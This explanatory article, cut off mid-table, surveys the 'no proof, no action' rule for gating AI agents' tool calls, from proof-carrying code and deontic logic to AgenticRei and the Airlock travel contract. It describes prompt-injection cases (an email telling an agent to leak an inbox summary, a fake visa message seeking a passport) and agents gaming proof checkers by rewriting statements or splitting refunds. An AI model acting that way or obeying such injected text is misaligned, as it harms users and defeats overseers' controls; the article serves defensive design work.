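# No proof, no action: requiring AI systems to justify consequential actions before taking them

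## The rule, its parts and its origins

"No proof, no action" is a rule for controlling AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions, usually through software tools. An agent might send an email, pay an invoice, delete a file or book a flight. An action covered by the rule runs only if a justification for it has passed a check. The burden of proof is on the side that wants to act, so an action can be stopped without anyone showing that it is dangerous.

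The rule usually covers consequential actions, meaning those whose harm would be serious or hard to undo. Computer security has used versions of the idea since the 1960s. People began discussing it again in 2025 and 2026, as companies gave language models authority over money, files and messages.

### Five parts, one refund

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI customer-service agent to refund 2,500 dollars for a returned laptop, and the agent decides to pay. The rule applies when the agent sends its request to the payment system. This request is a tool call, through which the agent tries to do something outside itself.

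The shop must first decide which actions the rule covers. If the rule covers every refund above 500 dollars, it catches this 2,500-dollar refund and lets a 20-dollar one through. But it also lets through 125 refunds of 20 dollars each, which add up to the same amount, so deciding which actions to cover is harder than it looks.

The next part is the statement the agent must show to be true. For this refund, it might be that the customer paid at least 2,500 dollars for the order, that the laptop has come back, and that no earlier refund has gone out for it. When the rule demands a formal proof, this exact statement is called the proof obligation. The justification is whatever the agent offers to support the statement, which here might be a payment record and a scan from the warehouse.

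The checker, or gate, is a component outside the agent that examines the justification and then runs or refuses the action. It has to be outside because an agent that could approve its own refunds would not be constrained by the rule. For the same reason, the gate rather than the agent should set the statement to be proved, since the agent could choose one that is easy to prove.

The last part is the default, which determines what happens when no acceptable justification arrives. Under this rule, the 2,500 dollars stay where they are. Engineers call this convention default-deny, meaning that the gate refuses any action that nobody has shown to be permitted. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), by contrast, describes gates on tool calls that let the original call through whenever the gate's own code crashes, to avoid adding false blocks (refusals of safe, permitted actions). *Before the Tool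 Call* (2026) specifies the reverse. If the agent's credentials have expired or the gate cannot load its policy (the written rules on what is permitted), the gate must refuse the action. A gate that lets actions through when it fails does not follow the rule, however good its checks are when it is working.

Let *a* be a covered action, S(*a*) the statement that must hold for it, and *j* the justification. The gate runs *a* only if Check(S(*a*), *j*) accepts, so it blocks even a safe action that has no *j*. An accepted action is sure to be harmless only if the check never accepts a false statement and S(*a*), when true, rules out the harm. Much of the difficulty with the rule comes from these two conditions.

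"Proof" is used loosely in the slogan, and at least four kinds of thing can serve as *j*. A formal proof is a derivation in a formal language, with steps that a program can check. It could show that the refund keeps the month's total under a fixed budget whatever fee the bank adds. Certified evidence is a checkable record of a particular fact from a source other than the agent, such as the warehouse's signed scan of the laptop. A credential of authority, such as a manager's signed permission for refunds up to 3,000 dollars, shows that someone entitled to allow the action has allowed it. An argument in words gives reasons that a reader has to weigh, such as that the laptop came back a day late but the couriers were on strike.

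These fail in different ways. A program can check a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but the warehouse scan is only as reliable as the warehouse. The manager's permission doesn't show whether the laptop came back. The story about the couriers needs a judge, and a judge can be misled. Recent work does not always distinguish these kinds, though some papers make clear which they mean. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) does not treat a coding agent's work as tested or finished until fresh evidence satisfies a gate, and it defines "proof" as evidence the gate will admit.

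### Logs, tests and training

Most organisations that run agents rely on other controls. One is to record what the agent does and review the log later. But by the time a reviewer finds a bad refund, the money has gone. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that when a system records breaches instead of preventing them, a clever attacker can undo the record.

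Testing before release has a different weakness. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer applies an old remark about software to the evaluation of AI models: tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. The problem is worse for models because their output varies from run to run, so a model can pass a test once and fail it the next time. A gate checks each proposed action, such as a refund, so it does not have to predict how the agent will behave later.

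Training an agent to behave well shapes its dispositions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which proposes that every tool call carry a proof, points out that such training can make compliance more likely but can't guarantee it. The gate doesn't depend on the agent's dispositions, so a well-meaning agent and a hijacked one need the same justification for the same refund.

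Consent pop-ups come closer because they stop the action until someone answers. But they require a decision without supplying a justification, and Meijer observes that people who see enough of them start clicking "Allow" without reading. The older controls are still useful alongside a gate. Logs, for example, can show which actions the gate should have covered but didn't.

### Where the idea comes from

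The default is the oldest part of the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Their best reason for it is that a faulty mechanism that grants permissions tends to fail by refusing, which someone soon notices, while one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the shop forgets to write a rule for gift cards, default-deny leads to a customer complaint within hours, while default-allow leads to losses that may take a year to find.

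The same paper also sets out a principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. Its glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that serves as "incontestable proof" of the holder's authority. So the idea of credentials was there from early on, but the holder of a ticket did not have to justify any action.

Proof-carrying code dates from the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes its use for packet filters, small programs that applications run inside the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else. Because these programs could not be assumed safe, the kernel published a safety policy and required each program to come with a formal proof that it obeyed the policy. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter could then run at full speed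 with no further checks.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gave the method its general form. The code's producer and consumer each compute the same logical formula from the program and the policy. If the formula is true, the program is safe. The producer finds a proof of the formula, and the consumer checks that proof against the formula it computed itself. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe. The consumer has to trust its own policy and a small checker, but doesn't need to know who wrote the code. Necula and Lee called finding the proofs the main practical difficulty.

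Two years later, Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, adapted the method from proving that a program is safe to proving that someone is authorized to act. In their example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob has published three assumptions: he trusts Charlie to say which cryptographic key belongs to whom, a certain key is Charlie's, and Alice has the authority to approve a reading of foo. Alice sends a request signed with her key, a certificate in which Charlie confirms that the key is hers, and a proof that the request should be granted under Bob's assumptions. The proof starts from the certificate, which Charlie's key signed, so the statement in it is Charlie's. Bob trusts Charlie about keys, so the key it names is Alice's. That key signed the request, so the request is from Alice, who has the authority to approve the reading. Bob's server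 verifies the two signatures and checks each step of the proof.

Appel and Felten wrote, "We put the burden of proof on the requester." They wanted a logic rich enough for each application to define its own notions of delegation and trust, and in a logic that rich no general procedure can find a proof of every true statement. The server therefore could not be sure of settling requests by itself, but it could always check a proof that someone else had found.

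In *A Proof-Carrying Authorization System*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2001) renamed the method "proof-carrying authorization" because it establishes permission rather than identity. They built it into a web server and browser. In their scenario, a student's browser requests a page of exam answers and receives a statement to prove. Its first attempt fails. The browser then obtains from the server the rule that students on the course may read the page after 8 p.m., fetches a certificate of enrolment from the registrar, and submits a complete proof.

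Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello brought the idea to robot ethics in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). They proposed that robots perform only actions proved permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro applied the idea much more broadly in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they imagine secure hardware controlling drones, robots and chemical synthesis by checking each action against a formal specification.

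Proposals multiplied once AI agents began calling tools. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a language model proposes actions and a small runtime, audited in the proof language Lean, decides which of them take effect. Some related proposals check actions before they run but don't require the agent to justify them. For example, *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a verifier that inspects an agent's shell commands and catches 95.8% of invalid ones, with a 10.0% false-positive rate.

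The exact phrase "no proof, no action" is rare, but one small venture, the Ouroboros Project, uses it. Its *No-Proof No-Action Gate* puts a high-risk AI system into a visible no-action state when required proof, authority or scope is missing. A first version came out in June 2026 with *When proof is missing, the safest action is no action*, which lists what a refusal should record: the missing proof, the missing authority, the reason for stopping and the evidence that would allow another try. The project uses "proof" to mean an "engineering evidence envelope" and says it does not offer a complete mathematical proof of behaviour. Its gate is closer to certified evidence and credentials than to Necula's proof-carrying code.

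### Meijer's case for proving first

Meijer, a programming-language designer who has worked at Microsoft and Meta, makes the fullest recent argument for the rule. He starts with the example of an agent that has two harmless-looking tools, one that fetches email and one that sends it. A user asks the agent to summarize her inbox, but one message contains instructions to send the summary to an outside address and not tell her. The agent complies. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model does not reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it is only supposed to read. By the time the user sees her summary, the attacker already has a copy. A monitor that interrupts the agent halfway may also be too late, because the agent has already read the private mail.

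Meijer's remedy takes execution away from the model. The model writes its whole plan as a small program before any email is opened, so nothing in an email can add a step. But a poisoned tool description or a dishonest user could still get the leak written into the plan itself. The plan therefore runs only if a verifier finds that it complies with a policy, for instance that no data from the inbox may flow into a message to an address outside the company.

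In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) defends the default by comparison with criminal law. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person harms society more than freeing a guilty one. He thinks the reverse holds for agents, because an unsafe action may do great damage, while a refused agent can write another plan with almost no effort. He is right about the effort, but a refusal can also harm other people, such as the customer who is owed 2,500 dollars while the agent fails to find a plan that passes. His argument is convincing where the harm from an unsafe action is grave or permanent. It therefore supports the rule for consequential actions, but gives much less support to his broader demand that agents take no action at all without proof.

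On cost, he relies on the gap between finding and checking. Solving a hard Sudoku can take a long search. Checking a completed grid means reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Let the model do the search, then, and let the gate do the reading. If the model offers a bogus proof the checker throws it out, so nobody needs to trust the model or its proof. Meijer likens this to banknotes, which are hard to make and easy to check. (He also mentions credit-card checksums, a poorer comparison, since anyone can compute a valid one.)

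Meijer's favourite precedent is bytecode verification. Before the Java platform runs a compiled program, a verifier checks that the program follows basic rules about memory and types, and a program that fails never starts. Millions of machines have worked this way for decades, so "generate, verify, then execute" is a well-established pattern. The analogy is weaker on the content of the rules, because Java's designers fixed one set for every program, while an agent's gate has to enforce rules about spending and disclosure that differ from one business to the next. Meijer accepts that each business will have to write its own rules in formal terms.

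One of Meijer's worked examples also departs from the Sudoku picture, because the solver on the gate's side does the searching and the agent supplies a plan with no proof attached. The example is based on a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for one dollar. The dealer's rules define a set R of permitted deals, the agent's plan defines a set P of deals it would make, and the plan passes only if P is a subset of R. An automated solver looks for a deal in P that is not in R and finds the one-dollar sale, so the plan fails. The check takes little computation because Meijer restricts the language to simple if-then rules, similar to database queries, which a solver can handle automatically. Appel and Felten instead used a richer logic and left the search to the requester. A designer can therefore keep the gate's computation low either by limiting what the rules can express or by requiring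 the agent to supply the proof.

Meijer calls the arrangement "watertight", which is fair for the checker but too strong for the arrangement as a whole. The written version of Meijer's 2026 talk *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* limits the guarantee to the rules and the model of the tools that the proof covers. If someone at the dealership types the floor price as 1 dollar instead of 10,000, the one-dollar sale passes the check.

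## What must be proved: permissions, prohibitions and duties

In Meijer's car-dealer example, the policy was a single set of permitted deals, and the verifier rejected any plan outside it. Most policies are more complicated. The shop's refund rules probably list things staff may do, must do and must never do, and they may not cover a customer who wants the refund as gift-card credit. A gate can require proof that the policy permits an action, but "permits" can mean two different things, and only one of them gives the protection that "no proof, no action" is meant to provide.

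### The logic of may and must

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with permission, prohibition and duty. It took its modern form in work by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. The standard system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, adds one operator to ordinary logic. Must(*p*) means that there is a duty to make *p* true. Logicians define the other notions from it:

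- May(*p*) means that there is no duty to make *p* false.
- Forbidden(*p*) means that there is a duty to make *p* false.
- Optional(*p*) means that there is no duty either way.

The system also assumes that duties never conflict, so Must(*p*) rules out Must(not *p*). It follows that every duty is also permitted. The system further assumes that if it ought to be that *q* holds whenever *p* does, and *p* is a duty, then *q* is a duty too. It does not allow us to infer that *p* happens from the fact that *p* is a duty, because people break rules.

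For a gate, this means that a proof that the agent must pay a refund is enough to prove that it may. It also means that the proof obligation must specify the exact action. If *p* cannot happen without *q*, then permission for *p* implies permission for *q*, because a duty to avoid *q* would also be a duty to avoid *p*. An agent could therefore use a rule that permits a 20-dollar refund to prove that "some refund to this customer" is permitted. If the gate required only a proof of that vaguer statement, the agent could then pay out 2,500 dollars.

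### Permitted, forbidden or neither

By these definitions, every action is either permitted or forbidden, because May(*p*) is the denial of Forbidden(*p*), but we can't always prove which. Suppose the shop has only two rules: staff may refund a returned item to the card that paid for it, and nobody may send a refund to a stranger's card. From these rules we can prove that a refund to the original card is permitted and that one to a stranger's card is forbidden. We can't prove whether gift-card credit is permitted or forbidden, because neither rule covers it.

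A gate that allows only provably permitted actions blocks the gift-card credit, while one that blocks only provably prohibited actions allows it. As long as the policy is consistent, the two gates differ only on actions like this one, where neither permission nor prohibition can be proved. That is still a big difference for an AI agent, which can come up with actions that nobody considered when writing the rules.

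Philosophers call an explicit permission "strong" and the absence of a prohibition "weak", and *Obligation free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* credits von Wright with this sense of strong permission. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter in the Gifford Archives, von Wright kept a separate symbol for "may" because he thought it debatable whether "may" and "must not" can be defined in terms of each other. Default-deny requires strong permission, so an agent has not justified its action if it can show only that no rule forbids it.

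Software can easily end up with the weak kind of permission. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses a programming language with two sorts of negation. One holds when the program fails to prove *p*, and the other only when it proves that *p* is false. The paper treats *p* as permitted whenever the program cannot prove that *p* is false. This fits the standard definition of May, but a gate that used this test would allow the gift-card credit to be paid.

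An organisation can close the gap by adding a rule that forbids whatever it has not expressly permitted. The two gates then give the same result. It is still useful to record whether each refusal came from a specific prohibition or from this default rule, since the default may apply only because someone forgot to write a rule.

### Robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues chose the stricter test for their robots, whose ethical code was written in a deontic logic. They wanted proof that the robots take only permissible actions and that they perform all their relevant duties, allowing for ties and conflicts. A gate can enforce only the first requirement, because it can block a forbidden injection but can't give one that the robot has neglected to give.

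Their method starts with an ethical code in English. They don't take sides between ethical theories, and a hospital could combine utilitarian rules on painkiller doses with absolute rules on mercy killing. Specialists translate the code into formulas, then add general truths (if A is later than B and B is later than C, then A is later than C) and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. From all of these, the robot's software searches for step-by-step proofs that human overseers can read. If it can't reach a verdict, the robot stops acting while people settle the case. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that the method is useless where nobody can write down an ethical code, and they advise against using robots for life-or-death work in those settings.

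The worked example involves two robots on a night shift in intensive care. R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but expected to recover. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support, without human authorisation, to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither happens. Only delaying the drug is bad, only ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst.

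For each of the hospital's four candidate codes, the software tries to prove that the best outcome will follow if the robots fulfil their strict duties.

| Code | Duties it creates | Outcomes it leaves open | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 must end life support | Life support ends, and the drug is on time or late | No |
| J-star | As J, and R2 must delay the drug | Life support ends and the drug is late | No |
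| O | R2 must not delay the drug | The drug is on time, and life support continues or ends | No |
| O-star | As O, and R1 must not end life support | Life support continues and the drug is on time | Yes |

The proof for O-star is short. O-star includes O, so R2 has a duty not to delay the drug. O-star also gives R1 a duty not to end life support. The robots fulfil both duties, so neither harmful action happens, which is the best outcome. The proof fails under O alone because O implies nothing about R1.

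The hospital chooses a code before the robots start work, whereas the proposal would require a proof for each action. The difference matters under code O, which has no rule about life support. Ending life support is therefore neither provably permitted nor provably forbidden, and the hospital cannot prove that R1 will leave the machine on. If a gate had required a proof of permission, R1 could not have switched the machine off, and code O would have been enough to save the patient. The gate would be less useful to the patient in pain, because refusing to release the drug is itself a delay.

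Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, repeated the example in standard deontic logic. They used a general-purpose theorem prover to test whether obeying each code guaranteed the best outcome, and again only O-star did. The proof took 2.6 seconds, and another program took about as long. That is slow for two robots with one questionable action each. Bringsjord and colleagues had expected software to handle theories of up to four million formulas.

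### When the rules contradict each other

Bringsjord and colleagues also describe a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient beforehand. If Jones does not operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient that an operation is coming. In fact, Jones does not operate.

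This situation has probably occurred in some hospital. But in standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply a duty to tell the patient, and the last two imply a duty not to. Duties cannot conflict in this logic, so the statements contradict each other.

In classical logic, a contradiction proves everything. Suppose both X and not-X can be proved from a policy. From X it follows that at least one of X and Y is true, for any Y. Since not-X is also proved, Y must be true. If Y is "the agent may empty the shop's bank account", the agent has a valid proof of permission. A gate that requires such proofs would then allow every action, even if its checker worked perfectly. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured default-deny because mistakes in it tend to end in refusal, but a contradictory policy has the opposite effect. A gate that acts unless prohibition is provable would block every action, since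 every prohibition is provable too.

One precaution is to test the rules for consistency before using them, and Furbach and colleagues recommend their prover for this. Testing them once isn't enough, because Jones's rules are consistent until Jones fails to operate. Likewise, the shop might have one rule that it must refund every laptop returned within 14 days and another that it must not refund an order under fraud review. These rules don't conflict until someone returns a laptop from an order under review. The gate would therefore have to repeat the test each time it received a new fact.

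### Exceptions and priorities

The usual remedy is to let rules have exceptions. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an example from Plato's *Republic*: people ought to return what they borrow, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. Such a rule is called defeasible, meaning that its conclusion follows if its conditions are proved and no exception can be proved.

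Defeasible deontic logic combines such rules with permissions and duties. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of some rules above others. When two rules conflict, the higher-ranked one blocks the other's conclusion, so no contradiction arises. If the shop ranked its fraud rule above its refund rule, it would not refund the suspect laptop.

If neither rule ranks higher, a cautious logic draws neither conclusion, so a gate that requires proof of permission refuses the action. Piazza and Sabatini prefer a bolder approach, which accepts a conclusion if at least one consistent way of applying the rules supports it. They worry that the cautious approach would discard too many genuine duties. That worry is reasonable for an agent working out what it ought to do, but in a gate the bolder approach would let the agent pick whichever reading of the rules permits its action.

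The logic can also handle Jones's case by using fallback duties, which specify what to do if you have already failed to do what was first required. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues tested this in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is forbidden, but a green sign gives a permission that overrides the prohibition. If the cube is in the centre illegally, a fallback duty requires the arm to move it out. The software discards any planned push that it predicts will break the rules.

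Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds. The arm kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs, nearly six times as often as an arm without the rules. When the arm knew the cube's exact position, the figure rose to 93%, so most of the failures came from errors in perceiving and predicting where the cube would be. The fallback duty was triggered 129 times, 68 of them when the cube was not in the centre.

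Exceptions also make a gate's job harder, because a new fact can defeat a defeasible proof, while an ordinary proof stays valid whatever facts come to light later. So the gate can't just check the steps of the agent's proof, as Bob's server did in Appel and Felten's scheme. It also has to look for exceptions that the agent left out. Suppose the shop permits refunds unless an order is under fraud review. If the fraud database crashes, the gate can't prove that the order is under review, so it allows the refund, even though it is supposed to deny by default. The shop could fix this by requiring a certificate from the fraud team that the order is clear.

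Ranking rules is different from penalising violations. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses a policy language with permissions, duties, "normally" rules and preferences between rules, but its hospital scheduler adds a penalty for each violation. Putting one nurse on a night shift that needs at least three adds 7 points, and the scheduler will still do this if the alternatives have higher penalties. This is a sensible way to draw up a rota, but it isn't a gate, because a big enough benefit can outweigh any violation that carries only a penalty.

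### AgenticRei

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies deontic rules to agents that run on language models. Its prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each tool call and each message to another agent, and reduces it to the actor, the action and its target. A reasoning engine outside the agent checks these against the policy and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". "Default-deny" covers undecided actions and every internal failure, such as a timeout. As in Meijer's example, the gate does the reasoning. The agent can present credentials but doesn't submit a proof.

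The policy language has permissions, prohibitions, duties attached to permissions, and waivers that release an agent from a duty. A separate statement can give one named rule priority over another.

For example, an agent may install software on a company-managed machine, but the permission carries a duty to notify the chief information security officer. When the agent asks to install something, the gate allows it and adds the text of the duty to the result the agent receives. Another component records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. The gate enforces the permission, but the system only tracks the duty, and the software is already installed by the time the alarm goes off.

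In the data-export example, the company forbids exporting any regulated dataset. A second rule permits it for an agent with a credential from the company's compliance authority named in the policy, and a priority statement places this permission above the prohibition. An agent with no credential, or with one from another issuer, is refused.

In one example, an agent may make a high-value payment only with approval from the treasury, and it must then report the payment to the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. If the recipient belongs to a legally exempt class, a waiver cancels the duty to report, but the agent still needs approval.

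In preliminary measurements on a single machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds from end to end for each decision. The query took less than 1 millisecond, and sending messages between programs took the rest. AgenticRei is much faster than the theorem provers in the hospital example because its engine computes most conclusions when it loads the policy, so each action requires little more than a lookup.

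The prototype only simulates credential checking. It compares the issuer's name with the names in the policy but doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential with the right name on it would pass. The timings therefore don't include signature verification. Joshi and colleagues were still working on signature checks and on connections to the software that companies use to run agents.

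### Can ordinary policy engines do the same?

Many companies already use policy engines to decide which requests to allow, with rules written in languages such as Amazon's Cedar or Open Policy Agent's Rego. Joshi and colleagues argue that such languages can't express most of their examples. They are right that these languages can't express some of the structure in the examples, but they overstate how much this affects what an agent can do.

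AgenticRei refuses any action that lacks an explicit permission, and in the data export example the only permission to export requires a compliance credential. A single Cedar rule that allows export with that credential would therefore allow exactly the same exports. The prohibition and the priority statement only change the label on some refusals.

Named priorities would matter if another rule also permitted exports, for instance one that let project members export their own project's data. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the rule's author would have to write the compliance exception into the prohibition. That works, but it becomes awkward when several departments write overlapping rules. With named priorities, an auditor can see which rule takes precedence, and someone can change the order without rewriting either rule. However, a mistaken priority can let a permission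 override a prohibition, which Cedar's fixed order prevents.

Joshi and colleagues also point out that in AgenticRei, one prohibition on reading health information can cover every kind of record classed as health information, including kinds added later. They warn that in Cedar or Rego a new kind of record would be "silently unprotected" until someone updated the list. That is true only if a broad permission already covers the new record. Otherwise the request would be refused by default-deny, which they accept these engines can also provide.

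Their argument is strongest on duties, which are common in written policies. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, found 443 rules in the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand: 308 duties, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. An engine that could handle only permissions and prohibitions would miss more than two-thirds of these rules as written. Their system recorded one rule overriding another only 12 times.

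Many duties can be rewritten as conditions, however. "Students must pay tuition fees before each semester" can be enforced by refusing to enrol anyone who hasn't paid. In the installation example, the company could require proof that the agent has already notified the security officer, and either Cedar or Rego could then enforce the rule. This would be stricter than AgenticRei's version, because the agent could not install first and then fail to send the notice.

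The conversion fails for duties that an agent can fulfil only after acting, such as reporting whether the installation succeeded. Rego can return extra data with its decision, so it could include a reminder of such a duty, but another program would have to track the deadline. AgenticRei also uses a separate component for this, which can only raise an alarm if the agent misses the deadline.

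## Machine-checked proofs for single actions

AgenticRei's gate works out every answer itself, so its policies can contain only rules that a program can settle immediately. Proof-Carrying Contracts, which Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the hard reasoning to the agent. For each tool call, the gate builds a statement, the agent supplies a formal proof of it, and the gate checks the proof. The contracts also differ from AgenticRei's policies in that they describe what must stay true, such as "spending never exceeds 2,000 euros", instead of listing permitted actions. The agent may do anything that it can prove will keep this true.

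### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. Both sides therefore sign a formal contract with three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
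- The passport has gone to nobody except the designated consulate.
- Every hotel on the itinerary has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a judge that both sides appointed in advance.

The gate, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the Airlock, holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, which is separate from the travel budget. The agency's agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose only exits are the contract's five tools. It can use these to have a hotel rated, book a room, download mail, send the passport and collect the fee. Every call, even to download mail, needs a proof.

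To collect the fee, the agent must prove that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. The gate then pays the agency without needing the family's approval again. If the consulate refuses the visa, or the contract runs out after 30 days, the family gets the 300 euros back.

### From a tool call to a proof obligation

A state describes everything relevant to the contract: the money committed, the people who have received the passport, the ratings, the bookings, the progress of the visa, and the time. The constraint, written C, is true of exactly the states that meet all three conditions.

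Each tool comes with a model of the states that could occur once a call begins. The model must cover states in the middle of the call, failed calls, and changes that other people cause in the meantime, such as a new email. It may include states that never occur, but it must not leave out any that can. If 900 euros are already committed when a 600-euro booking begins, the model allows two totals, 900 euros if the tool hasn't recorded the booking and 1,500 if it has. The constraint and the tool models together make up the specification.

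The agent may see only part of the state, called its view. In the travel contract, the agent can see the records and the mail it has downloaded, but not the contents of the passport.

Now let *a* be a tool call and *v* the agent's view. Let Model(*a*, *s*, *t*) mean that the tool's model allows state *t* after *a* begins in state *s*. The proof obligation is:

∀*s*: (View(*s*) = *v* ∧ C(*s*)) → (∃*t* Model(*a*, *s*, *t*) ∧ ∀*t* (Model(*a*, *s*, *t*) → C(*t*)))

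In words, the condition covers every state *s* of the running contract that would give the agent this view and that satisfies the constraint. From each such state, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must also satisfy the constraint.

The proof has to cover every such *s* because the agent may not know which state it is in. If the view left out the amount already committed, the agent couldn't rule out that it was 2,000 euros, so it couldn't prove that even a one-euro booking was safe. If the view showed only that the amount was below 1,000 euros, the agent could prove that a 600-euro booking was safe, but not an 1,100-euro one.

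Without the demand for at least one outcome, the agent could collect its fee on the first day. The model of the fee-collecting tool allows outcomes only from states in which the agent has finished the job. From any other state, "every outcome satisfies the constraint" is true because there are no outcomes, just as "every elephant in this room is asleep" is true of a room with no elephants. The agent could prove it, and the gate would pay the fee. Because the proof obligation also requires that an outcome exist, the agent has to prove that it has finished the job.

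The part of the formula after the first arrow is a weakest precondition, an idea from a 1975 paper by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. It is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees a given result. If the total must stay within 2,000 euros after a booking of *q* euros, the weakest precondition is that the committed amount plus *q* is at most 2,000. The condition "at most 500 euros committed, and *q* at most 600" would also guarantee the result, but it would rule out many harmless bookings.

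The gate builds the proof obligation from the contract, the models and its own copy of the view, so that the agent can't substitute an easier statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a proof-submission system in which AI agents did this by changing the notation so that a hard statement became trivial. A gate can prevent this by building the statement directly in the checker's internal language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

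The agent writes its proof in Lean, a proof language, or has another program write it. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the gate runs exactly the call that the statement describes, once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message. The agent can then repair the proof or try a different action.

### Two bookings and a passport

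Suppose the agent has booked the first night at Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. It now requests a 600-euro room there for the second night. The possible totals are 900 and 1,500 euros, both within the 2,000-euro budget. The rating is high enough, and the booking doesn't affect the passport. The proof requires little more than checking that 900 + 600 ≤ 2,000, which Lean's automatic tools can do. The gate accepts the proof and makes the booking.

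The agent then asks for the third night at the same price. The possible totals are now 1,500 and 2,100 euros. The second breaks the constraint, so the statement is false. No proof of it will pass a correct checker, and the gate refuses the request. The agent could still prove that a 500-euro room was safe, since that would bring the higher total to exactly 2,000.

These totals count commitments rather than charges, because a hotel may charge the account later. The payment tool adds the maximum charge to the total before it sends the instruction. If it waited for receipts, the total might still be zero after all three bookings, and the agent could commit 2,100 euros with a valid proof each time.

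An email that appears to come from the visa office tells the agent to send the passport to an outside address, and the agent submits the request to the gate. The sending tool's model includes an outcome in which the passport reaches that address. The constraint allows the passport to go only to the consulate, so the statement to be proved is false and the passport isn't sent. This holds even though the outgoing email might bounce, because the proof has to cover every outcome the model allows.

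The gate refuses without recognising the message as an attack. The agent also cannot paste the passport into another message, because it never receives the contents, and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient. When the agent later asks to send the passport to the consulate, it can prove that the constraint will hold, so the gate sends the passport.

The agency's commission causes no trouble either. The agent first tries to book the agency's partner, Hotel Belvedere, for 260 euros. The price is well within the budget, but the hotel has no rating, so the gate blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5.

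### Keeping a proof valid during the check

Writing and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change before the call runs. While the agent works, the gate repeatedly runs an automatic control step, which keeps the contract within its constraint or closes it. After each step, the gate publishes a new numbered view.

A request therefore specifies the view it relies on and an allowance of *n* control steps. The agent has to prove that the call would be safe in every state reachable within *n* steps from any state that fits that view. The gate runs the call only if no more than *n* steps have passed since that view.

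In a simplified version of an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent runs jobs on rented computers. The budget is 100 euros, the bill stands at 60, and each control step can add up to 2 euros. The agent wants to make a call that could add another 25. With an allowance of 5 steps, the bill could reach 70 before the call and 95 during it, so the agent can prove that the call is safe. With an allowance of 10 steps, the bill could reach 80 and then 105, so no proof exists. A longer allowance gives the agent more time, but the agent must then prove that the call is safe even if the bill has risen further. In the travel contract, only the agent's own bookings change the total, so waiting does not weaken a proof about the budget.

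The gate also rejects a request if one of the agent's other calls has run since the view named in the request. Without this rule, the agent could prove both 600-euro bookings from the view that showed 900 euros committed. Each proof would be correct, but together the bookings would bring the total to 2,100 euros. For the same reason, an accepted proof allows only one call.

### What the theorems guarantee

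The main theorem is that the constraint holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The contract can start only in a state that satisfies the constraint, and every later operation keeps it satisfied. Each of these operations is either a control step, which the contract's designers have already proved safe, or a tool call with an accepted proof. That proof covers every starting state the agent couldn't rule out, including the actual one. If the tool's model is complete, the proof also covers everything that can actually happen during the call.

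This first theorem is about the recorded state and needs four assumptions. Two more assumptions extend it to the real world, and a seventh extends it to every agent, including a malicious one.

| Assumption | A failure that would break the guarantee |
|---|---|
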